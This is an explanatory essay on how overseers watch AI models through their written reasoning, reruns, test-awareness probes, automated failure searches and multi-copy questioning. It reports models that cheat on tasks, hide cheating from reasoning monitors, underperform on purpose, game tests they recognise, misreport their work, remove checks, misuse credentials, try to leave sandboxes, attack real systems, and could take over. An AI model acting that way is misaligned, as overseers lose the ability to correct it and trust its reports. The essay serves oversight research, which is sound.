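A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real reasons for the model's answer. It is monitorable if it reveals enough for a reader to predict or detect what the model is doing. Suppose a model writes that it will make the program print the expected result because the test is faulty. If the test is fine and the model's real reason is only to pass it, the stated reason is false, but the overseer still finds out about the cheating.

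Researchers often test faithfulness with hints like those Hollinsworth and colleagues used to test their probes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Experiments since 2023 have found that models often switch without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models trained to reason do better than others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, though at a fairly low rate.

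People disagree about how much this matters. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its decision, as 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it examined did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, since any explanation leaves something out.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thinks of a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR repeated and modified Anthropic's hint experiments. When the model needed complex reasoning to use the hint, it almost always wrote that reasoning out. METR also built a detector that identified with high accuracy when a model had used a hint, even if its written reasoning was unfaithful. Such detection is more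 useful to an overseer who wants to catch misconduct than a complete account of the model's reasons.

### Why hard tasks need the text

Most of the case for reading a model's written reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers argue that models must use this text as working memory on long tasks.

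The argument rests on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each fragment of text, a transformer passes activations up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as text and reads it again. Suppose each of a model's 100 layers can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text at least nine times.

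This shows that some of the information a model uses on a hard task must pass through the text. The argument also needs a second premise, that people can by default understand that information when they read it. If both premises hold, and if the worst harms, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, take long planning, then a reader has a chance to see the plan. Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, and rely on it less because a model's habits can change.

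A model can need its written reasoning without putting anything incriminating in it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read, which is still useful for writing down train schedules. Korbak and colleagues concede that the harmful part of the reasoning might stay in the activations while the text looks harmless. How likely this is depends partly on how much a model can do without writing.

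### What monitors caught in 2025

When models misbehaved in early experiments, their written reasoning often revealed it, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used another model to read the reasoning of models doing coding tasks, and reliably caught cheating. Attempts to catch deliberate underperformance on tests had mixed results.

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning may catch far more than one who sees only its actions. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) reports that monitors reading only the reasoning detected about 96–98% of harmful side tasks, while monitors seeing only the actions detected 8–20%. These figures are for models that had not been told to hide the tasks and so had no reason to be careful about what they wrote.

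In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured two properties of a model's written reasoning. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade both from 0 to 4. To check the grader, they scrambled some chains of thought and cut steps out of others, and the scores fell as expected.

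They then graded five models' responses to hard tests of science, mathematics and visual puzzles, including only responses with correct answers. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. In some of the occasional failures, the reasoning never mentioned the answer.

High coverage means that the text contains reasoning that leads to the answer, though the model may have reached it another way. Emmons and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. They recommend it as a check that takes few resources and that developers can run before release, alongside tests in which a model tries to evade its monitors.

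### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers can test the necessity premise by making a model answer without writing any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* does this with mathematics problems. It estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.5.

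Across a wider set of questions, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the ability to complete tasks without written reasoning had grown about half as fast as the ability to do software tasks with it, which had doubled every 182 days. The two rates diverged after GPT-4 because most later gains came from reasoning in text. This was good for overseers, who could read that text.

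GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke from that pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released earlier in 2026. At the rate Redwood found, that increase of more than three doublings would take about three years. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* estimates that the earlier trend would have put Astra between five and nine minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

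A long plan to deceive a developer would probably take much more reasoning than even 30 minutes of a person's mathematics. But the figure undermines any safety argument that assumes a model's need to write out its reasoning won't change. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for ways to establish that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. Developers would have to check this again for each new model.

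### Necessary reasoning that leaves things out

The premise can also fail in a less obvious way. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning would mention the facts about a patient that had influenced its diagnosis. They used tasks, such as difficult medical diagnosis, that the models could hardly ever get right without written reasoning.

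For each fact, they ran the model many times with the fact in the prompt and many times without it. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when the fact is there and p₀ when it isn't, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact must have influenced. Suppose the fact raises the model's success rate from 45% to 60%. Then R is 0.25, so the fact influenced at least a quarter of the correct answers. If only 5% of the chains of thought behind those answers mention its influence, the monitorability score is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2, where 1 is the maximum.

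The diagnosis results cover only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the answer without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The result depends on the assumption that a fact with a measurable effect is important enough to mention, which is debatable when the fact only tips a close decision.

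A model can need written reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when what the overseer is looking for itself takes many consecutive passes. They think this was probably the case in an earlier experiment by Emmons and others, in which monitors did almost perfectly.

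This condition is stricter than the one in the original argument. A model may need a lot of written reasoning to produce a long report, but it might need none to favour one supplier. Reading this reasoning should work better against a sabotage plan with many dependent steps than against a slight, consistent bias in the model's judgement.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Developers can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor through training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not directly push the reasoning to look good. The reasoning may then contain things that training would have removed from an answer, such as an intention to cheat. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues trust such reasoning more than the reasoning that earlier models wrote on request, which developers had trained to look helpful and harmless like any other output.

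Training a model with a grader that reads its chain of thought can teach it to leave cheating out of its reasoning. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests on a coding task. Honest attempts pass a fifth of the time, and cheating always works. The developer adds a grader that subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning describes a cheat. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 on average, a cheat described in the reasoning earns 0, and a cheat the reasoning doesn't mention earns 1, so training favours the unmentioned cheat. Without the grader, both kinds of cheating would earn 1, and the reward wouldn't favour leaving anything out.

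The grader would do better if the model had to work out a cheat in writing before using it, because the model would then lose its reward if it left the cheat out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also think that some supervision of the reasoning could make models safer, and call for research on the trade-off. But any detector that developers train against has a similar problem, and in this case they would lose evidence they already had.

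OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that graders saw the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

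Hiding a model's written reasoning from graders doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to sound agreeable may affect the reasoning too. If developers use the reasoning to find cheats and then close the loopholes, the remaining cheats may be the ones that models don't write about. Showing the reasoning to users would let more people report problems, but it would also give companies a commercial reason to make it look safe. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether to show it, but they asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

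### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published such results for GPT-6 Astra, which were worse than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra could sometimes keep evidence of misconduct out of its reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning a task required.

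Monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. In each test, the model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The question may be about whether a hint influenced the model's answer, the steps the model took, or a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor sees the reasoning, the actions or both. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the monitor's score as the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

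Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost nothing. When the two models wrote equally long texts, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed.

The gap didn't close everywhere. In one test on health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Bürger and colleagues found much the same with patient sex. In some coding tasks, Astra described a way around a rule as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but it makes a monitor's job harder.

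Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hints. That doesn't make up for the loss, because monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's do when Astra is in use, generally scored lower than with Sol. Actions also reveal little about some kinds of misconduct. For example, a model that fails a test on purpose can look exactly like one that can't pass it.

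The UK institute could still generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than in earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Outside overseers may have less to read, since the institute found that the summaries of reasoning available to users were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated cyber tasks.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. Korbak, who now works there, attributes the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence rather than to grading or a change in design. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that capability explains part of the decline but argues that the drop is too far off the earlier trend for capability to explain all of it. Another possible cause is that the training data now includes many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

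Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a technique Astra uses to a small extent. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing the next fragment. If the model with 100 layers ran all of them four times, it could do 400 steps between fragments instead of 100, and would need the text less. OpenAI thinks the effect on Astra was minimal. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

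If capability is the main cause, the problem will be harder to fix, since developers intend to keep making models more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline past a certain limit unless it finds other ways to show that a model behaves well outside training. It hadn't published that limit when it released Astra.

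## Rewinding a model and running it again

Even if a model leaves its motives out of its written reasoning, its developer can rerun it from a saved state and watch how it acts in the same situation many times. The model won't remember any of the earlier runs. Suppose a model that manages a company's accounts approves a suspicious payment. The developer can restore the files and messages as they were a minute earlier and see whether the model approves the payment again. The developer can then delete a remark that the auditors are on holiday and run the model another hundred times to see whether it approves the payment less often.

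Reruns of the same input usually differ, because the software picks each fragment of text at random according to the model's probabilities. A developer who saves the random numbers as well can reproduce a run almost exactly, which helps in working out what happened. With fresh random numbers, reruns show how often it happens. (Such counts also provided the correct answers for training the observer described earlier.)

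Quintin Pope thought models were easier to study than people, partly because they can be rerun. Nora Belrose, his co-author on "AI is easy to control", argued that even overseers who could influence a model only through its prompts would be in a better position than they are with people, because they could run many controlled experiments.

Steven Byrnes objected that some future systems may keep learning while in use, as a brain does. Such a system would change as soon as it did anything, so results from earlier experiments might no longer apply. Belrose replied that researchers could make the learning part of the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in different environments. That helps if the researchers can guess what the system will learn from in real use, which gets harder the longer it runs.

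### Changing one detail

Adding one line to a prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark for measuring how agents behave. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but anyone can see the difference between the two models by counting how often they cheated, without any theory of what goes on inside them.

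Large effects take few runs to detect. By the usual formula, about 35 runs with the line and 35 without it give a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 of each.

Reruns can also test for a motive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a variant of this experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. In one version, the researchers told a model that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would stop it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

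The overseer still has to think of the right detail to change. An overseer who never suspects that the remark about the auditors' holiday matters will leave it in every run.

### Two answers from one starting point

Rewinding can reveal something that no single run does. The clearest example comes from cryptography. In 1989, Claus-Peter Schnorr published a protocol that lets one party, the prover, show that it knows a secret number x without disclosing it. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number q, which means that only the remainder after division by q counts. It works as follows:

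1. The prover picks a random starting value k and sends the verifier a scrambled version of it. The prover can't change k afterwards without being caught.
2. The verifier sends a random number c, called the challenge.
3. The prover answers with s = k + cx (mod q).

The verifier also has a scrambled version of x, and can use the two scrambled numbers to check that s is right.

If q = 11, the secret is 7 and the starting value is 4, a prover given the challenge 2 computes 4 + 2 × 7 = 18 and answers 7, the remainder after division by 11. This answer is consistent with every possible secret. For example, a prover with the secret 1 and the starting value 5 would also answer 7, as would one with the secret 2 and the starting value 3. At realistic sizes, the scrambled numbers don't reveal the secret either, because nobody knows a practical way to unscramble them.

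Now suppose the verifier can rewind the prover to the moment after step 1 and send the challenge 5 instead. The prover computes 4 + 5 × 7 = 39 and answers 6. The starting value is the same in both runs, so it cancels out when the verifier subtracts one answer from the other:

x = (7 − 6) / (2 − 5) = 1 / (−3) = 7 (mod 11).

(Dividing 1 by −3 here means finding the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by −3. That number is 7, because −21 is one more than −22, a multiple of 11.)

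The verifier has to rewind the prover to a point after it picked its starting value. If the prover picked a new one, the verifier would have two equations with three unknowns and couldn't solve for the secret. The owner of a model can actually rewind it, whereas a verifier in ordinary use can't rewind the prover. Cryptographers only imagine the rewinding, to prove that a prover who can answer different challenges must have the secret.

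This is a theorem about a protocol, and it would apply to a model only under strict conditions. The saved state would have to determine whatever the overseer wants to find out, as step 1 determines k. The model's answers would have to depend on that information by a rule the overseer knows. The overseer would also need a way to reject false answers.

The first condition can fail in ordinary conversation. Suppose a model says it has thought of an animal and invites questions. An overseer who rewinds it to that point many times, asking different questions each time, may get answers that don't fit any one animal. The model then probably hadn't settled on an animal, even though each conversation would have been consistent on its own.

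The last condition is harder to meet. Schnorr's verifier can check every answer with arithmetic, but an overseer who asks why a model approved a payment has no such check. Contradictory answers still show that something is wrong. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that everything is right, because the model may give the same false reason every time.

### How many runs it takes

Reruns have a more everyday use in finding failures that are too rare to appear in a handful of tests. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

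(1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 reruns.

If n runs produce no failures, the formula also lets the overseer be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce a failure at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Real failure rates can be so low that such testing takes a very large number of runs. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To show by testing alone that a rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. A model that misbehaved in 0.01% of its tasks would still do so about 100 times a day if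 it did a million tasks daily.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Three thousand reruns of one prompt measure how often the model fails on that prompt, but give very little information about other prompts. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 with a set of tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Anthropic said it withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the tests were many variants of just three scenarios and the model often said that it recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the other tests without saying so.

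The overseer also has to notice each failure. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, they need twice as many runs to find the same number. When a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice first thought the program had bugs, because the model's description was so convincing. The model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid what the code did.

The overseer needs far more runs if the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Suppose the model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs where it believes it is unobserved, and never otherwise. If it believes this in 1% of tests, it will misbehave in one test in 100,000, and the overseer will need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A batch of 3,000 tests would show no misbehavior 97% of the time. If the same model believes it is unobserved in 90% of real use, it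 will misbehave 90 times as often there as in testing.

More generally, if u is the share of tests in which the model believes it is unobserved, the overseer needs about 3/(pu) runs. This assumes that the belief varies by chance from run to run. If the model recognises a particular scenario as a test every time, rerunning that scenario will never show the behaviour.

### Searching for failures

Running a long task hundreds of thousands of times would take enormous computing power, so researchers also search for failures directly. Transluce, which proposed large-scale oversight models, trains models to do this searching. One model writes a prompt, the model under study responds, and a third judges whether the response shows the behaviour the researchers are looking for. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that more of its prompts produce that behaviour.

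In 2025, Transluce used this method to search more than 40 million fragments of text. It found responses that involved self-harm, invented facts, anger at the user and encouragement of users' delusions. Its researchers think oversight suits this kind of automation because bad responses, like bugs in a program, are hard to find but much easier to confirm. Some failures are harder to confirm than others. A person can see that a model has insulted a user, but might miss a subtle bias in safety research even when reading the transcript.

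Similarly, OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for failures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. Some had fabricated records without telling the user.

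A search like this can prove that a failure exists, and an overseer can then rerun that case to study its causes. It can't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because the searching model chose prompts that were likely to cause it. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to an unsuccessful search either, because it requires a random sample. The searching model's prompts may also look artificial, and the model under study may recognise them as a test.

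### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI noticed that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes said things like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya later went back through o3's training and found that the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced such awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6%. This happened during training meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training, and none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

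Over the same period, the model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded, who might be monitoring it and what would earn a reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to decide what their characters do. In one test, metagaming rose steadily even though the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw similar increases in more recent training runs, and suspect that training may favour metagaming because thinking about the grader helps to earn a high score.

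Other developers' models have also become better at recognizing tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. In the OpenAI study that Infobae describes, six models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. OpenAI says that each generation gets better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted.

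Models may recognise that they are being tested more often than they say so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that models which don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. It also describes an earlier benchmark that asked nine leading models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

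A model's activations may show that it is aware of being evaluated even when it doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in the first prompt that it was talking to a real user, and in the second that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's and averaged the differences across pairs to get a direction in activation space. On six open models, the position of new prompts along this direction separated ordinary conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

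On a set of honesty tests, however, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores hardly predicted which responses would contain one. This may mean that the models recognise tests without saying so. But the probe may have partly detected the difference between test questions and ordinary chat, which a model can represent without concluding that someone is testing it.

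Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. When behaviour does change, it can get better or worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told in a prompt that it was in a benchmark. The six OpenAI models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in a test of whether they respected warnings than in similar real situations.

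OpenAI's study suggests that this depended on what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick will think it should ignore the warning. The study matched test cases to real ones only roughly and covered only six models. Still, an overseer can't correct a test result just by assuming that the model behaved better than it would in real use.

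Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Making tests harder to recognise

If more realistic tests led the model in the earlier example to believe it was unobserved in half of its runs instead of 1%, the overseer would need 6,000 runs instead of 300,000. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, mentions tests that start from transcripts of real internal work and use realistic infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that its models may still recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. OpenAI has found that a simulation based on real conversations can also fail, because a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

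Overseers can also steer a model during a test, which means changing its activations so that it behaves as if the test were real. They find a direction, such as the one Heidari and colleagues computed, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave in tests as it did with real users. They knew how it behaved with real users because they had trained that behaviour into it. The overseer of an ordinary model doesn't have a known behaviour to compare with.

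Anthropic has steered models that it later released. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes experiments from 2025 in which steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention being tested less often. With Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as going along with harmful instructions, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic offered another explanation, which is that the model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. In that case, steering would have removed a defence that the model also has in real use.

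Training a model not to think about tests is riskier, because it may learn to hide the thoughts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't rule this out even after ordinary safety training. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of capability training and the model's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started behaving well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

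In another test, where a high score would stop o3's deployment, its metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs over the same period, and its misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### What can't be rewound

Restoring a model doesn't undo what it did to the rest of the world. If it sent an email or damaged someone else's computer, the recipient still has the email and the computer is still damaged. Developers therefore run risky tests in sealed environments, and the safety of these tests depends on how well the environment is sealed.

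Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that were not sealed off from the internet. Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a piece of hidden information. The prompt said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

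In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could restore its models exactly as they had been, but it had to contact the organisations and ask them to repair the damage. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the disclosure hadn't noticed anything.

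Here the models believed they were in a test and were wrong. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and carried on anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

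Anthropic thinks the models might have acted differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. Researchers could test that by rerunning the models in a properly sealed copy of the environment. Rewinding can therefore help explain an accident, if the overseers survive it and still control the model.

Joe Carlsmith's main concern is an accident that people might not be able to undo, in which a model takes control from them. Overseers can't test whether a model would do this by giving it a real chance, because they couldn't rewind the world if it succeeded. Carlsmith notes that people face the same problem with one another, and the record of those who have gained absolute power is mixed at best.

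One alternative is to stage a fake opportunity that the model can't distinguish from a real one. Overseers can safely test how well a model tells fake situations from real ones, but they may find that it always succeeds. The overseers have to produce a convincing fake, while the model only has to check it, so the model benefits if checking is easier than producing. In Carlsmith's example, a model waits for evidence of much better technology, and it can probably verify that progress more easily than people could fake it.

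A model that can't tell fake opportunities to misbehave from real ones may still act on them only rarely. Suppose staging a fake opportunity is so expensive that overseers can stage only ten before release, and the model acts on 1% of the opportunities it sees. It will pass all ten tests about 90% of the time. If it later has 1,000 real opportunities, it will almost certainly act on at least one.

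Waiting is also risky for the model, because its overseers may keep testing it as technology improves or find a way to stop it before it acts. Carlsmith also suggests developing enough scientific understanding of how models' motives form to predict what they would do with a real opportunity. For example, researchers could create models with some of the ingredients of scheming and study what makes those ingredients more or less likely to appear. They can rerun those models as often as they like, but they would still have to judge whether the results apply to a more capable model in a situation nobody can stage.

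## Questioning separate copies of a model

Besides comparing what one model does across reruns, an overseer can start several copies and compare what they say. Police do something similar when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose both suspects say they were at a restaurant together on the night of a robbery. The detective asks each one where they sat, who paid and whether it was raining when they left. They can answer from memory if the story is true. Otherwise, their answers will match only if they agreed on these details beforehand or happen to make the same guesses.

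This works only if the suspects can't communicate once the questioning starts, since otherwise the second could repeat what the first said. They also mustn't know the questions in advance, or they could rehearse. Finally, a consistent lie has to be harder to produce than the truth. If each suspect claims to have been at home alone and asleep, the detective has almost nothing to compare.

The owner of a model seems better placed than the police to meet the first two conditions. Copies can't communicate with each other unless somebody connects them, and the owner can save a copy mid-conversation and decide later what to ask it. The third condition depends on what the questions are about.

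### What a weak checker can verify

Computer scientists have worked out how much questioning can achieve under ideal conditions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power tests a claim by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier picks some questions at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

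With one prover, the verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, though it may need an enormous amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. A computer could try every possible game in turn, remembering only the current one, but there are far too many games to get through. A verifier who can ask the prover follow-up questions can check the answer in polynomial time.

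With two provers that can't communicate, the verifier can check a "yes" answer to any problem in a class called NEXP. Each such answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time, but the proof may be far too long for the verifier to read. NEXP contains PSPACE and is believed to be much larger, according to "MIP*=RE" (2020), a paper on provers that share quantum entanglement.

A small puzzle shows what the second prover adds. Each of three towns has a road to the other two. The provers claim to have painted every town red or blue so that each road joins towns of different colours. This is impossible, because two of the three towns must share a colour. But if the verifier asks a single prover about any two towns, the prover can always answer "red" and "blue".

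Now suppose the verifier picks a town at random for each of two separated provers. If both get the same town, their answers must match, and if they get different towns, their answers must differ. Neither prover knows which town the other was asked about, so neither can adjust its answer. Whatever they planned beforehand, their answers will break one of these rules for at least two of the nine possible pairs of questions. Their chance of passing 20 rounds is less than 1%.

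However large the network, the verifier names only two points and hears two colours, so a weak verifier can check a proof too long for it to read. The provers may plan together as much as they like before the questioning. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) compares them to suspects who share a strategy before the police separate them.

The theorems assume that the claim is definitely true or false and that the verifier never makes a mistake. But many claims an overseer cares about, such as "this research plan is sound", aren't definitely true or false, and all human overseers make mistakes.

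### When the checker makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption that the checker is perfect. In its setup, a person questions one language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Suppose a check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q when the person carries it out correctly, which happens with probability at least c. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

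q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

and passes n checks of this kind with probability at most q̄ⁿ. This holds however cleverly the model adapts its answers.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, an organiser who compares the two entries can reject the schedule at once. Confirming that a schedule has no conflicts is harder. Suppose it has to meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time. If the schedule fails one requirement, each check has a 0.95 probability of missing it, so it takes 59 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, which is slower than checking all 20 requirements once.

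Random checks save work when each check is likely to reveal any error. For example, to check the claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so five passes are enough to catch a wrong product reliably if the person makes no mistakes. Someone who does each check correctly 90% of the time needs six passes, and a correct product then has at least a 53% chance of passing all six. At 99% reliability, five passes are enough, and a correct product has at least a 95% chance of passing them all.

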